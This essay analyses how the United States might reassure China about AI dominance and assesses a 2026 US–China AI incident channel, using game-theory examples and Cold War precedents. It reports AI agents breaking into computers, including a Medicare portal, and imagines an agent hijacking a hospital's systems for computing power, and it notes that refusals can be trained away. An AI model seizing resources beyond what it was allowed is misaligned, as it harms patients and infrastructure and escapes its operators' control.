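A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent may automate its weapons or strike early, so its rival has a selfish reason to reassure it. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested that the United States reassure the Soviet Union through small concessions. It would announce a concession in advance, carry it out on schedule without waiting for a treaty, and invite the Soviet Union to respond however it chose. The United States could take a larger step if the Soviets reciprocated, and it would lose little if they took advantage, because it would keep its nuclear weapons throughout.

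President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. This fits Osgood's theory, but the three governments had already agreed to hold talks. The United States had also finished a large series of tests the previous autumn, so a Soviet official could reasonably have wondered whether Kennedy had given up anything he wanted.

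Andrew Kydd's work on trust suggests that a gesture of restraint is convincing only if it requires a sacrifice that a cautious state can accept but an aggressor cannot. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union could defend itself without those tanks but would have needed them to invade Western Europe.

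### Promises from a state that may become much stronger

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a similar gesture about AI. It would have to convince its rivals that it would never use superior AI to threaten their survival, even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and see two reasons why it would be harder than what Gorbachev did.

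One difficulty is that the balance of power may shift after a state makes a promise. Gorbachev's military cuts avoided this problem because they made the Soviet Union weaker. An American promise about AI would have to bind a country that might soon be far more powerful than when it made the promise. A penalty that seems severe today, such as losing trade with half the world, might hardly matter to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

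The other problem, called the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and may become more ambitious before then if dominance comes within reach. No leader has ever held that much power, so rivals have no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

### Which costs would still matter to a dominant state?

Patell and Guest use invented numbers to test the four kinds of costly signal in a formal model based on Fearon's. In the model, country A may soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, and country B can either attack first or wait. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B doesn't.

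| | Restrained A gets | Aggressive A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B waits and A dominates it | 0 | 50 | −100 |

Suppose B will attack unless A accepts a sunk cost to prove its good intentions. A restrained A should accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive A should accept up to 70, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 50 by dominating B. An aggressive government should therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, which is the opposite of what Kydd's condition requires. Instalments fail in the same way, because A owes them whether or not it dominates B.

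Tied hands could work if A would lose more than 50 by breaking its promise. Even an aggressive A would then hold back. B still couldn't tell which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to. Such a large penalty would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which a dominant state could ignore. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might rather be admired for their prosperity than rule as tyrants, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

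Reducible costs do better in principle. A could place something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if A broke its promise. If the deposit were worth more than 50, an aggressive A should keep its word whatever voters or foreign governments thought.

Escrow would be hard to arrange. If A got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack after that. Patell and Guest suggest that A could instead keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The chips could stay there indefinitely because A could still use them remotely. If A attacked B, the host could seize or destroy them. If A were powerful, it might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and B at the same time.

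The size of the deposit is a bigger problem. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5 per cent of it would be worth 0.5 per cent. To keep its relative value, the deposit could grow with the economy, or include things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Escrow also requires A to trust B, because in the model A loses the deposit if B attacks anyway. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

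A state also has difficulty showing that it will hold back because its intentions can change. In the example, B should wait only if it thinks the chance that A will dominate it is at most 20 per cent, because it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination. If each change of president brought an 8 per cent chance of one who would break the promise, the total risk would be about 15 per cent after two changes and 22 per cent after three. B might then attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

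Patell and Guest say that tied hands can fail when the president changes, but in their model a large enough penalty would restrain even an aggressive president. A change of president is therefore most dangerous when the penalty is small or the new president wants dominance much more than anyone expected.

### Could a country make domination impossible?

A foreclosure guarantee would leave the United States unable to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it later wanted to. Its future strength and intentions would then matter much less. For example, American developers might build AI systems that couldn't design devastating new weapons, or that would refuse to design them even on government orders.

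Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI model lacks the skills needed to design weapons, or that it will refuse to help design them. The skills may appear as a by-product when a model becomes better at science in general, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Refusals are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them.

Even if the United States succeeded, its rivals would struggle to verify that it had. Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that the known American systems were limited and that no secret ones existed. To rule out secret systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. They would also need to know that nobody had altered a model after they inspected it, since anyone with a copy of its weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests.

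A guarantee that covered only AI systems might also be too narrow. A model that refused to design weapons could still make a discovery in physics that human engineers used to build a weapon. It could also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each model refuse to help build one, but if they had chosen the limits badly, the mistake would be hard to correct. Someone with bad intentions could use the same technique to make other rules permanent.

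Patell and Guest also consider limits on the weapons themselves. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields" in 1986, meaning weapons that could be used only for defence. A missile might be unable to fire unless its owner had been attacked. But the owner could fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. Such deception would be harder with a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace, because it would only have to detect its own location. Either way, the rival would still worry about weapons without such limits.

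A related idea is to punish a first strike automatically, for instance by cutting power to the attacker's military data centres. A false alarm would then be very dangerous, because it could disarm a country that had not attacked.

### What could Washington do sooner?

Some measures need no new technology. Patell and Guest don't expect any of them to be enough alone, but think several together might be. Regular diplomacy, for example, would let American officials find out whether Beijing believed their promises before it was too late to do more. It would also give Chinese officials repeated chances to check whether American aims had changed, which would help with the type-shift problem.

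The government could also ask developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave. The United States already promised to respect sovereignty when it signed the UN Charter, so the principle wouldn't be new. Training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and a determined government could have the clause removed. But if the rules required a public process for removing it, rivals would get some warning.

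Chips that blocked certain uses would be harder to get around than a clause in a document. But they may take several more years to develop, and like other limits on AI systems, they could still allow research that looks harmless but leads to weapons.

Institutional checks would make it harder for a president to act alone. The Defense Department can keep details of its most secret programmes from all but a few members of the congressional committees that oversee them. It could promise not to do this with weapons developed using AI. However, foreign governments might take a new rule about such weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

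Congress could also demand a greater say over the use of force. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Such wording might miss an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert attacks would need separate rules, because a president can limit advance notice of them to a few congressional leaders. Chinese officials may doubt that any such law would hold, since American presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first.

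### How sure does a rival need to be?

These measures look inadequate if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. Patell and Guest's most hopeful point is that real rivals are likely to be much less certain. Rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that Americans would want to use it against them.

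Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then use it to dominate China. The overall chance of domination is about 29 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent at which B should attack in the example. If American gestures lowered the last figure from 60 to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall just below 20 per cent, and China should wait even though its leaders would still be suspicious.

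They might also expect to catch up within a few years. In that case, American restraint would have to last only until they did.

Partial reassurance would become less useful as Chinese leaders grew more certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it. If they were sure of both, they should wait only if they thought the chance that the United States would use it against them was below 20 per cent. This is a good reason to begin reassuring them early, while modest gestures can still make a difference.

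Boasting about AI is also dangerous. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces. He admits that companies seeking investment have more influence over such claims than the American government does. He also warns that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and believe actions more than words. Racing hard would make American reassurance less convincing, but slowing down might not improve China's opinion much.

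### Why is arms control so difficult?

A treaty that limited both sides could be more reassuring than promises from one side. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's systems closely. Because the same technology runs through the country's economy and armed forces, the inspectors would also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

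Suppose a verified limit on some military use of AI would be worth 10 to each of two countries. If inspections exposed secrets worth 3 to each, both countries should accept them. If the secrets were worth 15, both should refuse, even though they both wanted the limit. Inspections of nuclear power plants are closer to the first case, because they reveal little about a country's other weapons. Foreign officials inspecting an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data, and how the country used it.

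Vaynman and Volpe think governments could avoid some of this difficulty by making military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, and still launched space rockets from above ground. They did this for practical reasons, but it also made the two easier to tell apart.

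Leading states and AI companies could agree to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate networks or distinctive hardware. Vaynman and Volpe call such a group an "AI cartel". Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of large markets.

This would help most with weapons that are already easy to recognise, such as cruise missiles, and less with a general-purpose model in a commercial data centre. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each stage of AI at roughly the same time, so their proposal isn't designed for the sudden American lead that worries Patell and Guest.

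Some agreements avoid exposing secrets by doing without inspections. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes this agreement as a possible foundation for mutual restraint over AGI. The lack of inspections probably made it easier to reach, but also means that neither country can be sure the other is keeping it.

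### Could resilience do more than promises?

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which depends less on trust. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would also gather much better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare American society to cope with attacks and accidents. His strategy centres on this last part, resilience, which would include dispersing and protecting AI facilities, improving cybersecurity and planning how to keep essential services running.

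Mazarr's proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will come through many small advances, at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will often take years to turn into useful products. No single advance would then give one country control over the others. If he is right, the shift in power will be more like the gradual decline Powell describes, in which each side can keep its promises. Resilience would also help against terrorists using AI and systems that escape control, which Mazarr thinks are more likely dangers than a sudden bid for dominance.

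If Mazarr is wrong and one country suddenly gets far ahead, the country left behind might fear for its survival and break the promise not to attack that it made when it felt safe. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden change could act dangerously even if the change never came. He relies on resilience to make an attack less tempting in that case.

The AGI Rideout strategy is similar, but puts more emphasis on surviving a rival's lead. Besides making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could keep its options open even if China reached AGI first. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy, Frelinger said that expectations about the future, including self-induced fears of AGI, could lead countries to act unpredictably. A government that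 believed it could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to panic.

In the earlier example, if B found ways to reduce the harm of being dominated from 100 to 50, it could tolerate a 40 per cent chance of domination instead of 20. But B itself has to become more resilient. American resilience would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, and might stop Washington from attacking if China got ahead, but it would do little to reduce Chinese fears of American dominance. Washington may therefore have some interest in China's resilience as well as its own, though few American politicians would want to say this publicly.

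The Rideout strategy could create a security dilemma of its own, because weapons meant to counter China's new weapons might alarm Beijing. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller recommends better methods of tracing covert attacks, which would be useful under almost any strategy and would give a rival little to fear.

### Does restraint give too much away?

An American president who offered China any of these guarantees would probably be accused of surrendering an advantage. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve American interests, because a war with China would do the United States severe harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

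The strength of this reply depends on how likely an attack is. If a restrained A in the example thought there was a 10 per cent chance that B would attack, it should accept a loss of up to 2 to remove the danger, because it would lose 20 in a war. A risk of that size could justify diplomacy or a clause in a model specification, but probably not sending a large share of A's chips abroad. RAND researchers who studied preventive attacks over AGI thought the chance of war was low. If they are right, only measures that sacrifice little are easy to defend, at least for now.

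Restraint could also look weak, which would be dangerous if the rival were an aggressor. Some measures carry this risk more than others. A promise not to threaten China's survival would leave the United States free to defend Taiwan or respond to a cyberattack, so an aggressor would gain little from it. Weapons that couldn't fire first, or chips within a foreign government's reach, might give an aggressor something to exploit. Patell and Guest also worry that once the United States had a reliable way to bind itself, its adversaries might press it to make less reasonable promises.

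Chessen (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, makes a more general case for caution. He argues that every major strategy for superintelligence relies on unsettled assumptions, and that committing to one too early or too late closes off options. He wants the United States to build up its advantage while keeping its freedom of action. This makes sense for choices that Washington can safely postpone. But freedom of action includes the freedom to dominate China, which Beijing would want Washington to give up.

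## What could a US–China channel for AI incidents do?

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's computers over the summer, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting accidents. The channel is a confidence-building measure, a modest practice that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. A government can promise to report accidents without giving up the freedom of action that Chessen wants to keep.

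### What did the two governments agree?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed on the outline of a channel a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent describes a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers.

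The White House announced the result on 25 September. According to its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange would take place by November, and the two countries would open a channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry described the same two steps, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

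"SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the American text, both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text used "AI". Taken literally, the American term might exclude every incident so far, since few people would call the agents behind the 2026 break-ins superintelligent. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the difference may never matter, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could exploit it.

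The Trump administration wanted to keep the commitment small. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails",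 but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) he didn't explain what these would be or when they would apply.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November, and three days earlier Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December neither government appears to have said publicly that it had happened. Officials may have met without much publicity, perhaps during trade talks. This could easily cause confusion. After the September talks, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue, while Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that they had already held the first one.

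The fact sheet also leaves out the channel's basic terms, including what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether incidents would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

### What would make it work?

A warning has to get from a company's engineers to their own government, then to the other government, and then to the people dealing with the damage. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government could have a working channel to its rival but not know about the incidents it should report.

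Bessent wants developers to be liable for what their agents do, which would encourage them to prevent accidents but also to hide them. Suppose reporting an accident costs a company 10 in penalties, and hiding it costs 50 if the government finds out. If the chance of discovery is 15 per cent, hiding costs only 7.5 on average, so a selfish company hides the accident. It would report if the chance of discovery rose above 20 per cent, or if the government halved the penalty for companies that reported promptly.

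Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* also calls for consequences for failing to report. The commentary is by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney as saying that his state could act first because Congress may be slow. California could collect reports from the many developers based there, but the federal government would still have to pass them to Beijing.

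The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

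Suppose AI agents from each country get into 500 computers in the other every year, and five of these break-ins do serious harm. With Triolo's trigger, staff in each country would receive about ten messages a week, 99 per cent of them about minor incidents, and might stop reading carefully. With Chan's, they would receive five a year, but when they found an intruder that had done no serious harm and that nobody had mentioned, they wouldn't know whether it was a spy.

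Yuyuan Tantian's proposal to grade the risks could solve much of this problem. Governments could report serious incidents at once and list minor ones every month. The monthly lists would also show how common such intrusions are in peacetime. In the invented crisis over sabotage, country A struck partly because it didn't know how common hidden code like that in its power grid was. For the most serious incidents, such as one affecting nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks the report should reach both leaders quickly.

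The channel would also need people to answer it. Triolo recommends dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. The dialogue is currently part of the trade consultations that Bessent and He lead. They have the authority to make agreements, but neither is likely to be monitoring technical data when an incident happens. Tying AI safety to trade also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt both. In August 2022 China cancelled talks on military safety at sea because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

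The recipient then needs some way to check the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The sender could provide the addresses of the computers the agent had used and the time of each step, which the victim could compare with its own records. A match would show that the sender knew about the agent, but would not rule out that someone had ordered the attack. Practical help would be better evidence, because a government that wanted a hospital closed would be reluctant to hand over the key to the hospital's locked files.

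Such details can reveal secrets. An account of how an agent got in might show what a country's best models can do and where the victim's networks are weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value AI safety talks partly because they could help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which could give Chinese officials a reason to share less.

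The safest urgent message would contain only what the victim needs to stop the damage. Even this may reveal the flaw the agent used, which could exist in thousands of other hospitals, including some in the sender's own country. The sender might want to repair its own systems before telling a rival, which would delay help for patients elsewhere.

### One hospital, with and without the channel

Chan's example illustrates how much difference these arrangements might make. Suppose a Chinese developer's agent, looking for extra computing power to finish a task, breaks into the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio.

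| Hours since the break-in | Without a channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The agent jams the hospital's records system. Ambulances go elsewhere, and a patient dies on the way. | The same thing happens. |
| 4 | The developer finds the agent, shuts it down and says nothing. | The developer shuts it down and tells Beijing, as the law requires. |
| 7 | American investigators trace the intruder to servers in China. | Beijing sends Washington the servers' addresses, the time of each step and instructions for removing the agent's program. |
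| 12 | Advisers tell the president that this may be a rehearsal for a larger attack. | The hospital reopens. Investigators search other hospitals for the program and find nothing. |
| 30 | American hackers disable the servers, which also direct cargo at a Chinese port. | Washington demands compensation and a full explanation. |

The channel gives the president a reason not to retaliate before he knows what happened, but it doesn't save the patient or prevent a dispute.

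The effect of a message depends heavily on when it arrives. Suppose American officials initially see a 60 per cent chance that Beijing ordered the attack. Suppose they also expect Beijing to notify them before they have accused anyone in half of real accidents but only 5 per cent of ordered attacks, because attackers rarely give themselves away. Out of 100 cases, 3 of the 60 ordered attacks and 20 of the 40 accidents would bring an early notice. Receiving one would therefore lower the chance that Beijing ordered the attack to 3 in 23, or about 13 per cent.

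An explanation that comes after an accusation is much less convincing, because a guilty government would also want to offer one. If such explanations followed 80 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of ordered attacks, hearing one would lower the officials' estimate that the attack was ordered only to about 53 per cent. This is why the developer's report in the fourth hour matters so much. If a law gave companies two weeks to report, most explanations would come after the accusation.

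### Did earlier channels work?

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct line, usually called the hotline, which carried typed messages rather than speech. Typing gave translators time and made careless remarks less likely.

During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the hotline prevented a possible misunderstanding and also carried a deliberate threat. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria,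 and Johnson sent American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following one another closely, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep their ships clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop aiming weapons at the other side in mock attacks. Every year, officers from the two navies met to discuss what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued even when relations between the governments were poor.

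The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement could not prevent collisions that a government wanted. The captains understood one another in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea where the United States claimed a right of passage that the Soviet Union denied.

American experience with China is less encouraging. In 1998 the two countries agreed to set up a direct line between their presidents. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island. For hours, Chinese officials wouldn't take calls from American diplomats, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese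 counterpart. China refused and blamed the United States for creating the wrong atmosphere.

Chinese officials may have been silent because they had no instructions. Officials who don't yet know their leaders' position take a risk by saying anything. If so, an AI channel could help by giving technical staff standing permission to confirm that messages have arrived and to exchange server addresses, without discussing blame. The 1972 agreement similarly let naval officers deal with practical matters among themselves.

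But Beijing may also have stayed silent on purpose, to show anger or to make Washington worry, and better staffing would not prevent that. Some Chinese officials have long suspected that safety arrangements encourage American forces to operate closer to China by making it seem less dangerous. They could come to feel the same about an AI channel if reporting accidents seemed to give American companies permission to have them.

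Military contacts have grown recently. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Regular meetings help officers get to know one another, but these took place in a calm period, so they are only weak evidence that anyone would answer in a crisis.

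### Could a notice mislead?

The balloon affair also shows how a government can disbelieve an explanation. Beijing said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Washington said it was for spying, though some American officials later thought the wind had in fact blown it off course. If so, the Chinese explanation was partly true, but the claim about the balloon's purpose made the rest hard to believe. A government that truthfully said an AI agent had escaped, but lied about what the agent was for, might also be disbelieved.

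A government could also use the channel to pass off an ordered attack as an accident. In the hospital example, if a quarter of ordered attacks came with an early notice, the notice would reduce American suspicion only from 60 per cent to about 43 per cent. The trick would be risky, because investigators could compare the notice with the hospital's records and might find that the intruder had behaved nothing like a lost agent. An attacker could still use it once, when a few hours of doubt would be valuable.

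Governments may withhold bad news altogether. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within months, states negotiated a convention that required early notification of nuclear accidents. A break-in by an AI agent may be easier to hide than radiation that drifts across a border, because the victim may not notice any trace of it.

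A reliable channel also makes silence more suspicious. Suppose American officials expected an early notice after 90 per cent of accidents. If the hospital failed and Beijing said nothing, they would compare 57 ordered attacks with only 4 accidents and conclude that there was a 93 per cent chance Beijing had ordered the attack. But Beijing might be silent only because the developer had not noticed that its agent was missing, just as OpenAI may not have known about the Medicare break-in for weeks.

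There is a case for letting the victim of an AI incident ask questions through the channel as well as wait for a notice. If Washington asked, Beijing could reply that it didn't know of any accident but would order developers to check their records. Beijing could say this whether or not it was true, so the reply would be weak evidence at first, but a useful report a few hours later would make it somewhat more credible.

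### What lies beyond its reach?

The channel is designed for accidents and mistaken attribution, which caused the trouble in the hospital example. It could also help with inadvertent escalation if officials used it to explain actions such as moving AI computers onto a military base. They might do so only when the explanation was harmless.

A channel would do little to ease the fear of a lasting shift in power. The rising state in Powell's model can't commit itself to future restraint, however well it communicates. A truthful notice might even increase this fear. If Beijing reported that an ordinary commercial AI agent had got through an American hospital's defences in minutes, Washington would worry less about that attack but perhaps more about what Chinese military agents could do.

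The channel also could not stop a government from sabotaging a data centre as a warning, although the government could use the channel to say that it planned nothing more.

The channel could still be worthwhile despite these limits, because it would require little of either government compared with a promise of restraint that a powerful state might later break. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, but he thought talking could help both governments understand the risks. The success of such a small agreement would be hard to measure, since the public might never hear about a crisis that two duty officers had stopped.

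### What else have they discussed?

Other measures could make accidents rarer. Bessent said in his November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Sharing test methods could expose some secrets, but far fewer than sharing the models would. Using the same terms for the same dangers would also help the two countries when they later had to report one.

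Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in Shenzhen that AI should not authorise major military operations without human involvement, according to Bessent's account in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying.

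The two militaries are also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September visit. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress partly to disagreements within the American administration. If the memorandum covered uncrewed ships and aircraft, it could give their operators some of the rules that captains received in 1972, such as keeping a safe distance. A commander who saw a drone break those rules would still have to find out whether someone had ordered the violation.
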